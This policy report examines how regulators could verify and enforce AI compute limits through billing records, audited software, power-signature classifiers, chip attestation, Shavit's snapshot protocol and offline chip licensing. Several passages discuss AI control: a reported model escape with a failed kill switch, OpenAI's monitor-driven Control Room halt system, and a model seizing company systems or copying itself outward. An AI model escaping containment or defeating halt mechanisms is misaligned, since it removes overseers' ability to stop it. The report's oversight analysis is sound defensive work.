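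Ansari acknowledges that these ratings are one author's judgement of published work, made without a panel of experts. The conclusion that ordinary tools are sufficient for domestic rules is also limited to regimes like the EU's AI Act and Order 14110, neither of which depends on stopping a model within minutes. One chip function, workload attestation, does get a strong rating for domestic use, although it isn't ready. It would let a developer prove a fact about a training run without showing the regulator its code.

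### Whether software would be enough

Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, has argued that software may achieve the same ends as hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which advocates the hardware approach, also includes firmware and software changes in its list of possible modifications to an accelerator, along with new circuits and retrofitted parts. A software counter can run on chips that companies already own. Its makers could release it in months and fix faults as they found them, whereas a fault in a circuit lasts as long as the chip.

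Whoever administers a machine can change the software it runs. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, concern about this led the cloud industry to develop trusted execution environments, which use the hardware to isolate a program from the machine's operator.

When a developer rents chips, however, the cloud provider administers them, so the developer cannot rewrite the provider's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Their providers are not fully independent of them, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. But a provider that falsified records for a customer would risk prosecution itself.

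A developer that administers its own machines could replace the counting software between audits. Auditors could make this difficult by reading the code, comparing the running version with the one they approved, arriving unannounced, and checking the count against the electricity bill. To cheat, a developer would need several employees to take part in a fraud, which is a much bigger step than rounding down a number in a report.

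Software is better at measuring totals than at verifying the content of a run. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues judged that a cloud provider cannot yet verify the details of a workload without seeing the customer's code or data. To enforce a ban on a certain kind of training data, a regulator would therefore need either intrusive access or a chip that could attest to the data used. CNAS (2024) more broadly presents hardware-enabled mechanisms as a possible alternative to intrusive surveillance.

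### Where the ordinary means fall short

Cloud records don't help when a developer runs its own data centres. Google trains on its own TPUs in its own buildings, and Meta owns large clusters of Nvidia chips. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts at full power, so the electricity company knows the cluster is there. But neither the electricity company nor the chip seller knows what the machines computed. The developer's logs record that, but the developer could alter them. Signed counts would give the regulator a record that is harder to rewrite. They would be more useful at Meta than at Google, because Google signs the firmware on its own chips.

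Secret runs are harder to deal with, because a regulator can only subpoena records of something it suspects. A developer might train a model purely for internal use, so that no product launch drew attention to it. The main protection today is that many people would have to know about the run. That protection may weaken. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers are trying to automate large parts of AI research, and a run that AI agents had prepared and supervised would have fewer human witnesses. Governed chips could reveal that tens of thousands of accelerators had been working together for weeks, which would give inspectors a reason to visit. Inspectors already on site would learn little from the chips that they couldn't see for themselves.

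*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, argues that an AI catastrophe could be so far-reaching that punishing anyone afterwards would be pointless. It proposes chips with a second, secure processor that checks each computation against agreed rules before allowing it. The rules might cap the total FLOP of a training run, require a valid licence, or make developers build standard safety tests into training. If anyone tampered with the chip, it would permanently disable itself, perhaps by igniting a small charge of nanothermite.

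The memo's argument is most persuasive when training itself is dangerous. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). But the law can also act before anyone gets hurt. It can punish a company for starting a run without permission, and a judge can order the company to stop.

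Legal penalties work on managers who expect to be caught and fear fines or prison. They work less well on managers who believe that the first company to build a very powerful AI will be beyond punishment, or who are sure that the regulator is wrong and that delay would be a disaster. Anyone who thinks a frontier developer is likely to have such managers has good reason to want controls that the company cannot override. Speed is another reason to want them. A training run usually lasts weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to act, but a model that is copying itself to outside computers might need to be stopped within minutes.

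The technology the memo describes is far from ready. The memo expresses hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A forum post, *can hardware save us from software*, mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but adds that the devices are not ready for deployment and that there are no active projects to develop them. O'Gara and colleagues say the unsolved problems include resisting tampering, protecting the owner's secrets and handling the variety of cluster designs.

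The memo also argues that developers will obey limits only if they are confident that no rival can secretly break them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a similar worry at OpenAI. The company believes that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own recent pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants common rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed levels of capability.

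A regulator could give American companies confidence that their rivals are following the rules. Banks rely on examiners who see every bank's books, so they don't need to inspect one another's. Anthropic would not need signed messages from OpenAI's chips if government evaluators worked inside OpenAI and would act on a breach. Chips would help more if developers suspected the regulator of favouring a competitor, or if an agreement covered companies in several allied countries without a common inspectorate. The memo mainly covers international agreements, where this kind of trust is scarcest.

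### A halt switch inside the company

Emergency orders are difficult to enforce by ordinary means, since even an urgent court hearing can take a day or more. But a developer can build its own system for stopping models quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. They include a central system that tracks the jobs in which research models produce output, whether for training, evaluation or data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

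凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the connected jobs until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company's public services have their own shutdown procedures.

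This is very close to an operating licence, with refusal as the default, and it needs no new chips. A regulator could require every frontier developer to have such a system and could test it with surprise drills. It would also need to check what the system does not cover. Blocking a model's output stops reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but it does not stop the earlier stage of training on existing text, so the developer would need another way to halt that stage.

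A switch held by the regulator would mainly add independence from the company. It would hardly improve speed, because officials would need far longer than 35 seconds to gather evidence and decide, and a chip that relies on expiring licences keeps running until the current one runs out. Independence matters because OpenAI decides when to use Control Room and which jobs it covers, and its engineers can change the code. If the company disagreed with an order, it might go to court while the model kept running. Its managers would also know exactly how much a halt would cost. A regulator wouldn't bear that cost, so it would be more willing to stop dangerous models, but also harmless ones.

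A hacker, or a model that had gained control of the company's systems, might also try to defeat the switch by altering the software to approve every request. Refusing requests by default would not help then, because the system would appear to be working normally. A secret key and a checking circuit inside the chip would be harder to reach from ordinary software, though a firmware flaw could expose them too.

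The law could also let a resident inspector or the electricity company cut off a data centre's power. This would stop both old and new chips, whatever their firmware. It would also stop everything else in the building, including other customers' work, whereas a chip-level switch could halt a single cluster. Neither method would stop a copy of the model that was already running elsewhere.

### Choosing the means for a given rule

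A regulator can choose between ordinary enforcement, audited software and secured hardware by working through four questions:

1. **Would a breach show up in what the chips compute?** If the rule concerns revenue, incident reports, staffing or a public release, it would not. Ordinary enforcement has to be enough.
2. **Can someone other than the developer supply the evidence in time?** Ordinary enforcement also suffices if a cloud provider, an employee or an inspector can establish the facts before a breach does irreparable damage, and the penalty is large enough to deter one.
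3. **If not, can auditors make the developer's own software trustworthy?** They would have to read the code, test it without warning and compare its output with independent figures such as power use. Where the developer would sooner obey than commit a fraud that this might expose, audited software suffices.
4. **Could someone defeat that software and do irreversible harm before the auditors noticed?** The someone might be the developer, an intruder or the model itself. Only in this case does the rule need secured hardware, and the hardware helps only if nearly all the chips within the developer's reach have it.

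Ordinary enforcement is enough for most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. To find out whether a developer has passed 10^26 FLOP, a regulator can use billing records if the developer rents its chips, and audited software if it owns them. Audited software would usually suit a limit on training compute under the SAFE AI Act as well. The auditors could check the compute figures along with the developer's other safety records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

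A training licence would need secured hardware only if the run could do serious damage before anyone discovered it and the developer might go ahead regardless of the penalty. An emergency halt would need it if the model or a hostile intruder might already control the company's systems. No regulator can get such hardware at scale today, so for the next few years the nearest substitute is an on-site inspector with authority over the power supply. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research but not to pass laws that assume it will succeed.

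## Checking how much compute a developer has used

To check a developer's compute report, a regulator would first list every chip the developer could have used, whether owned or rented. It would then obtain records of what those chips did, work out which training run each block of work belonged to, and compare the totals with the report. If a large amount of chip time remained unexplained, it would investigate. Listing chips and comparing totals are ordinary audit work, but matching work to training runs is harder because neither a chip's electricity use nor its count of operations shows which model it was training.

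### From chips to FLOP

The calculation itself is simple:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

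Invoices and job logs show how many chips the developer used and for how long. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the chip's peak speed, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100, for example, works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the least reliable figure, because it usually comes from the developer. If the developer in the example reported 30% instead of 40%, its 29-day run would appear to have used only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American thresholds. If the true figure were 50%, the run would have crossed 10^26 FLOP after 23 days. Any percentage error in utilisation produces the same percentage error in the compute estimate. Such an error hardly matters for a company whose runs are ten times over the threshold, but it could determine whether a run close to the threshold is counted as exceeding it.

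The regulator can also estimate compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight. In training, computing how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The total is therefore roughly 6 × weights × tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit lists its training compute as 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the regulator would count only those weights. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify two sets of records so that they still agreed.

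A developer with a large fleet can hide a training run even when the records of its total compute use are fairly accurate. A million H100s provide 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million, which is less than 1% of that. Records accurate to within 5% would not reveal it. The regulator therefore has to account for the work job by job, using logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips and network records of which chips exchanged data. Most of the unexplained chip time will have ordinary causes, such as failed runs, repairs and abandoned experiments. For the rest, inspectors can ask for the saved weights and talk to the engineers.

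### What the different records prove

| Evidence | What it proves | What it reveals about the developer's secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and network records | A large cluster was working, for how long, and the most it could have computed | When and where the developer trains | Available now |
| Workload classifiers | Chips were probably training, not serving users or doing other work | Type and timing of the work | Usable where the customer cooperates; less reliable against disguise |
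| Existing chip counters | Operations, utilisation and traffic, if nobody altered the readings | How efficiently the developer's code runs | On chips now, but not secured |
| Secured on-chip meters | Each chip's total operations | Little beyond the total | Needs research and development |
| Attested workloads | A particular program ran on particular chips | Little to the regulator, once someone it trusts has reviewed the program | Partly on sale, but not as proof of a training run |

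Electricity records set an upper limit on how much compute a developer could have used. If 100,000 H100s run at full power for 29 days, they use about 49 gigawatt-hours and can perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The records would therefore show if a developer had understated its compute tenfold, but not if it had understated it by a quarter.

More frequent power readings can also show whether a cluster is training. In a large run, the chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a whole data centre. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In small-scale tests, the only disguise that worked required roughly two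 to four times as much compute for the same result. The method needs only two readings a second, and the meter can sit outside the developer's control. But nobody has yet tried the method on a real facility, and it would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports for workload classifiers comes from cooperative settings. Rahman and Tajdari have since tested a classifier on disguised workloads as well. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of these exposes weights or training data. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads.

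The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of 100,000 chips that only served users. A regulator looking for a frontier run could ignore scattered flags and look for thousands of chips that began training at the same time. The regulator would then know how long those chips had trained, but would still need their utilisation to calculate the compute.

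A different approach suits sites that a developer has declared to be for serving users only. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A detector built only from those recordings raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But at that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also requires recordings that cover all permitted work and nothing else. If the developer secretly trains a model while the regulator is recording, the detector may later treat training as normal.

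Counters inside the chip could measure utilisation, replacing the developer's own figure. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging and did not secure them against the chip's owner. Rahman and Tajdari say that where developers run their own machines, the hardware must prevent them from switching off or falsifying the readings.

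Some customers already collect such data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, uses a program on the customer's machines to report utilisation, power and the state of the links between chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100, it also has each chip sign a daily statement that its firmware is genuine and unaltered. The statement covers only the chip's configuration, not the utilisation figures. Still, a regulator could ask developers for these reports now, as a useful check on the job logs.

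A secured meter would sit in a part of the chip that the owner cannot alter, count operations, and sign the result. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another seals a separate secure processor in with the accelerator. This is easier to protect physically, but all data going in and out would have to pass through the secure processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip. The third and cheapest design adapts the chip's existing counters. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat but suggests using it in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate. That seems right for compute reports, since the regulator can check the counts against several other records.

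Secured meters don't have to reveal much. In the sealed-processor design by Petrie and colleagues, information leaves the chip only after the owner reviews and permits it, so a developer could withhold its counts until the regulator formally requested them. But the meter would count everything the chip did, including experiments and customer requests, so the regulator would still have to work out how much of the total each run used.

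### Attesting a rack and attesting a cluster

Workload attestation could help divide a developer's total compute among individual runs. The hardware would sign a fingerprint of its firmware and of the program it was running. If that program recorded each run's name, starting weights and operations, and an independent reviewer had examined the program, the regulator could rely on the record without seeing the developer's data. For a frontier run, the attestation would have to cover tens of thousands of chips working together.

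Nvidia's confidential computing keeps a customer's data and weights secret from whoever operates the server. According to Nvidia's release notes, it first supported one H100-generation GPU per protected virtual machine. Nvidia later extended the protection to whole servers with eight such GPUs, and its *Supported Platforms* lists multi-GPU support for Blackwell servers. Older accounts that say Nvidia hardware can attest only single chips probably reflect the first version.

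The protected unit is now a full rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. It reports that protected workloads run at up to 98% of normal speed. The platform is in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of these racks. In the abstract of a June conference talk, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a version of confidential computing that spans several machines, but they call it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. The system has to bind the parts together so that an attacker cannot pass off one component's answers as another's. Nvidia's documents do not describe a single attestation for a whole frontier cluster.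 A regulator could collect a statement from every rack and use network records to work out which racks belonged to the same run, but it would then rely partly on those records.

Google's TPUs can also attest in groups, at least when running finished models rather than training new ones. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes this for TPUs from the sixth generation, Trillium, onwards, in a service that runs Gemini models. The machines check one another's attestations before they exchange users' data. Google compares the attestations with its own internal reference values, and so far it only plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

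Confidential computing can also make a regulator's job harder. Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets frontier developers rent dedicated servers without trusting the cloud provider with their models or data. This protects the weights but limits what the provider could tell a regulator about the developer's work. The provider would still know how many chips the developer used, for how long, and how much power they drew.

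### Shavit's method: snapshots, inspections and repeated training

Shavit's protocol does not require one attestation for the whole cluster. It uses the weights as evidence, since each chip in a large run holds part of the model and keeps updating it. The protocol has five steps:

1. **Chips log snapshots.** At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also computes a short fingerprint of the copy and keeps it where the developer cannot change it. Because the timing is random, the developer cannot swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
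2. **Inspectors sample chips.** They choose chips at random from a list of everything the developer owns, check the serial numbers, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They can do this at the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site.
3. **The developer supplies a training transcript.** For each fingerprint, it must account for the run that produced those weights. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. At first the developer hands over only fingerprints of these, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
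4. **The regulator has segments re-run.** It picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. The result should come very close to the second checkpoint, though not match it exactly, because hardware introduces small random differences. This happens on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the developer's data stay secret.
5. **Software checks the rule.** On the same cluster, a program works out from the transcript how much compute the run used, or whether it included forbidden data.

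The sampling requires few inspections. Suppose 1% of a developer's chips took part in a hidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not having taken part, so the chance that a sample of *n* chips misses the run is 0.99^*n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299. About 300 random inspections would therefore find at least one participating chip with 95% probability, whether the developer had 100,000 chips or a million. To reveal the run, the chip must also have saved a snapshot during it. In Shavit's example, chips save one every ten days on average, so about 95% of them would have at least one after a month. That raises the required sample to 314. Shavit expects that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year.

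Larger runs are easier to catch. A developer with a million H100s would need almost a tenth of them to reach 10^26 FLOP within a month, and inspecting about 30 chips would be enough to find the run. To find a run on only 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000, but that run would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. However large the sample, it cannot find a run on chips that are missing from the chip list, and old chips without the logging firmware would have no snapshots to check.

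The transcripts are the least settled part. Shavit builds on "proof of learning", a method that lets developers prove they trained a model, but other researchers found ways to fake the evidence. A cheating developer would be harder to stop than the outsiders the method was designed to stop, because it knows the true history of the run and can use a lot of compute to invent a false one. In 2023, Shavit described a reliable and efficient test as an open problem, and in 2026 Ansari still ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

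The method also has practical problems. The firmware has to find the weights in memory and recognise when a chip is doing something else, such as modelling the climate. Developers would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because a single snapshot does not show how large its run was. Each checkpoint may take up terabytes. Developers could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes making every run start from random weights that the regulator can reproduce. But fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model from its existing weights, so the developer would have to link the fine-tuning transcript to the earlier one.

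A domestic regulator that only needs a compute total could use parts of the method without new firmware. Inspectors could choose checkpoints at random from the developer's storage, watch its engineers repeat a few hundred training steps, and measure the operations. Multiplying the average operations per step by the number of steps in the run would give an estimate that does not depend on the developer's utilisation figure. This would verify declared runs, but the regulator would still need the chip list and the job logs to find undeclared ones.

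### Whether the number measures what matters

Legislators base thresholds on training compute because it has broadly tracked what models can do and developers can estimate it before training begins. But a developer can report its compute accurately and still produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Ansari points out that distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a training run can all make thresholds ineffective.

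In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Training a student with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below even the EU's threshold, although training its teacher may have taken 10^26 FLOP. The usual proposal is cumulative accounting, which adds the compute used to train the teacher, or at least the compute that produced its outputs, to the student's total. This works well when one company trains both models, but a start-up that buys outputs from a large developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher. And if the teacher's full compute counted toward every student's total, the law would cover thousands of small models that are much less capable.

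Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because it can greatly change a model's behaviour with very little extra compute. California counts later fine-tuning toward its 10^26 threshold, so a developer can't stop just short of it and call the rest a separate project. But this rule does little to stop a criminal who downloads a finished model and retrains it on a few chips. Shavit accepts that small-scale training and fine-tuning can cause serious harm, but leaves them outside the framework because policing them through hardware would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

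Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as training. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Making the attempts involves the same arithmetic as answering users' questions, and it can use more compute than adjusting the weights. A rule that counted only the adjustments could therefore miss most of the run's compute. The simplest remedy is to count both. Chip counters would do this automatically, but the regulator would need job logs to tell the attempts from customer requests. Training transcripts are harder to adapt to reinforcement learning. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data in advance, which would make a false history harder to invent, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of that data during the run.

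Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute each time it runs. The model may reason for longer, or make a thousand attempts and submit the best one. None of this adds to its training compute. A regulator could require each developer to report all the compute it uses, but a popular service that answers millions of simple questions would have an enormous total without being especially dangerous. The regulator would learn more by testing the model with as much compute as a determined user could afford.

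Automated research is the hardest case for a threshold that applies to single runs. If AI agents run 10,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, they use 10^26 FLOP in total, but no experiment comes near a legal limit. Experiments this small do not need thousands of closely linked chips, so monitoring for large clusters would miss them. The agents may also discover a better training method, which would let the developer build an equally capable model with less compute.

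Developer-level totals work better here, particularly if they cover only research. The regulator could add up the chip-hours a company spends on research without attributing each one to a particular model, which removes the most difficult step in the audit. It would still have to separate research from customer service, and a company might be tempted to report some of its experiments as customer service. The total also would not show how much of the work people had supervised, so the regulator would have to find that out from staff and from the agents' own logs.

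Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. They apply regardless of how a developer made its model, and the June 2026 executive order already uses one to decide which models it covers. But testers can't examine a model until it exists, and they may miss some of its capabilities. Compute figures are available earlier. Shavit suggests combining the two, for example with a rule that models given more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must not exceed a set score on a chosen test. The regulator could then use a developer's planned compute to schedule tests at several points during the training run.

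## Licensing and halting training runs through the chip

Compute records help a regulator find a developer that has already broken a limit. Operating licences could stop a developer before it breaks one, because its chips would work only for as long as a signed permission allowed. No American law currently requires approval for a training run, so the procedure below assumes a new statute, perhaps one with permits like those in the Ban Superintelligence Act.

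### From application to expiry

Most designs build on "offline licensing", which RAND researchers proposed in January 2024. Under this scheme a chip needs no connection to the regulator while it works, since the licence is a small file that anyone can bring to it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie had exports in mind, but the steps would be much the same for a training licence at home:

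1. The developer applies. It describes the model it wants to train, states how much compute the run will need, and lists the ID numbers of the chips.
2. The regulator approves the run and grants a training licence, perhaps on condition that the developer tests the model along the way. Petrie would keep chipmakers out of this decision, because they might fear the bad publicity of a refusal.
3. The regulator issues an operating licence for each chip. The file contains the chip's ID, a serial number and an allowance of computing, and the regulator signs it with a private key. The chipmaker's servers can distribute the files.
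4. Each chip checks its licence. The signature rules out forgeries, and the ID prevents the developer from using one licence on many chips. The serial number has to be higher than on any earlier licence, so the developer cannot use the same one twice.
5. The chip works, and its firmware deducts the work from the allowance.
6. The developer asks for a renewal. Before agreeing, the regulator can demand attestations that the chips have used up their earlier licences, which stops the developer from building up a hidden stock. It can also send inspectors to look for missing chips.
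7. If no new licence arrives, the chip uses up what it has and stops. In an emergency, the regulator stops issuing licences and waits for this to happen.

Suppose the regulator approves a run of 10^26 FLOP and divides the total equally among 50,000 chips. Each chip receives 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At an average of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40% of an H100's peak speed, the allowance lasts 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

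*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes budgets in FLOP, but Petrie's firmware would count clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations, because every AI chip can track them. Cycles measure running time, regardless of how much computation the chip does. If the regulator granted 58 days' worth of cycles and the developer improved its code until the chips averaged 60% of peak speed, the run would reach 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To ensure the run stayed under 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to assume full speed and grant only 23 days. A developer whose chips averaged 40% would then have done just 4 × 10^25 FLOP when they stopped.

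Each licence is valid for only one chip, so when a chip breaks down, its replacement needs a new licence. Because the chips in a large run wait for one another, a single unlicensed chip could hold up a run of 50,000. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. Developers would therefore want to hold several small licences for each chip instead of one large one.

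### One large job or many small ones

The allowance limits the amount of computation but doesn't show what it is used for. Over the two months, the 50,000 chips in the example could train one model with 10^26 FLOP, train a hundred models with 10^24 FLOP each, or answer customers' questions.

A developer also needs licences for its ordinary work. If it has 500,000 chips with allowances for serving users, it could move 50,000 of them to an unapproved training run without any chip exceeding its allowance. A regulator can therefore use plain operating licences to shut down a company's chips or cap its total computing, but these licences cannot by themselves enforce a training licence for one run. The hardware would also have to control which chips work together, or keep a count that follows the computation from chip to chip.

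### How long a halt takes

A regulator can't rely on sending the chips a stop signal, because the owner controls every cable into the data centre and could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that withholding licence renewal is the only reliable remote off-switch.

A halt order takes effect only when the chips have used up their licences. With 58-day licences, an order issued at a random moment would take effect after 29 days on average, and later if the developer had licences in reserve. With one-day licences, the chips would stop within a day. The regulator would have to issue 2.9 million of these over the run, which is easy for a computer, but its signing service would have to work every day.

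A chip stops receiving licences both when the regulator refuses them and when the regulator's server breaks down. Any reserve that lets a developer keep running through a breakdown therefore also lets it keep running after a refusal. If its chips always hold a week's allowance, the service can fail for a week without interrupting work, but a halt can also take a week. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. Backup routes are a better remedy than larger reserves because they shorten breakdowns without delaying halts.

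Existing chips may not be able to handle daily licences. To record which licences it has used, a chip needs memory that its owner cannot reset, and Petrie's firmware paper estimates that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept a new licence only once every 18 days over a five-year life. Alternatively, the chip could send out a fresh random number each time for the regulator to sign and return. This requires no record of used licences, but it needs a way for data to leave the building.

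If a model is copying itself to outside computers, even a day is too long to wait for a licence to expire. A regulator would instead order the company to use its own halt system, like the one at OpenAI. Expiring licences would be the fallback if that system failed or the managers refused to obey.

### Four ways to build the control

| Design | What it can enforce | Cost | Weakest point | Prototype |
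|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Total use of each chip | Little new hardware; a licensing service | A single check that a skilled attacker might bypass | Intel sells something similar; Petrie's version is a paper design |
| Thousands of security blocks | Total use of each chip, more securely | About 0.5% of the chip's transistors, and a redesign | Keys and faults fixed in the silicon | Petrie reports none; some component circuits exist |
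| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure (flexHEG) | Conditions on individual runs, such as a compute cap | Target of 1–5% of data-centre cost | The enclosure, and software that must recognise a run | Partial: one that measures power |
| Limits on high-speed links | Size of a cluster | Encryption hardware and harder repairs | Training methods that need little communication | Ansari found no chips with such limits |

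Ansari reports that in RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 58-day run would take almost 16 years. The owner could probably still copy files and diagnose faults, which a complete shutdown would prevent. However, a company with a million throttled chips would have the computing power of 10,000 chips at full speed.

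Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, so the basic arrangement works commercially. A frontier developer could justify a far more expensive attack than an Intel customer could, because cheating might gain it a lead over its rivals rather than save it a fee. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months.

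Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each contains a random number generator, a circuit that verifies signatures, and a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each block also performs a simple task the chip needs, such as directing data left or right. When the counter runs out, the block stops doing its task and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control.

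One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This small share understates the burden, because engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout, and a fault in them could stop a legitimate customer's work. Each renewal also sends data out of the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, although 10,000 blocks that each sent a 128-bit number would need 160 kilobytes.

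The blocks store only the regulator's public key, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret. But the key and the signature method are built into the circuit, so nobody can replace them if mathematicians or quantum computers break the method. Petrie would therefore add other kinds of blocks, including some that use no cryptography. Each of these would store a 10,000-bit secret that the regulator also holds, and each monthly licence would have to include 50 of those bits. After five years, someone who had seen every licence would know about half the secret. Forging the next licence would take them about 33 million guesses, or roughly a year at one per second.

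The flexHEG design, which adds a second processor to check the chip's work, is much more ambitious. This guarantee processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and its memory, and could block any data going in or out. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposed writing the processor's rules in software, so that decision-makers could change them without changing the hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor block the chip unless the chip's owner installs an update about every three months.

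*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how such processors could count the compute in a single run. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of all the chips that contributed to the data and the FLOP each has performed. The receiving processor merges this with its own list, keeping the higher figure for each chip. The list has a separate entry for each chip because a single running total could count the same operations twice. If one chip performed 2,000 operations and sent the result to a second, which performed 1,000 and sent its result back, the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the true 3,000. The list for a cluster of a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

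A developer could try to reset the count by saving the weights outside the enclosures and loading them again as new data. Petrie and Aarne propose making developers wait months before using large amounts of unexplained data. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. The wait would also hamper a developer that legitimately wanted to fine-tune a downloaded model, unless an auditor vouched for the file. A developer could also train several smaller networks separately, each within its limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large network, and suggest that regulators watch for many similar runs at the same time.

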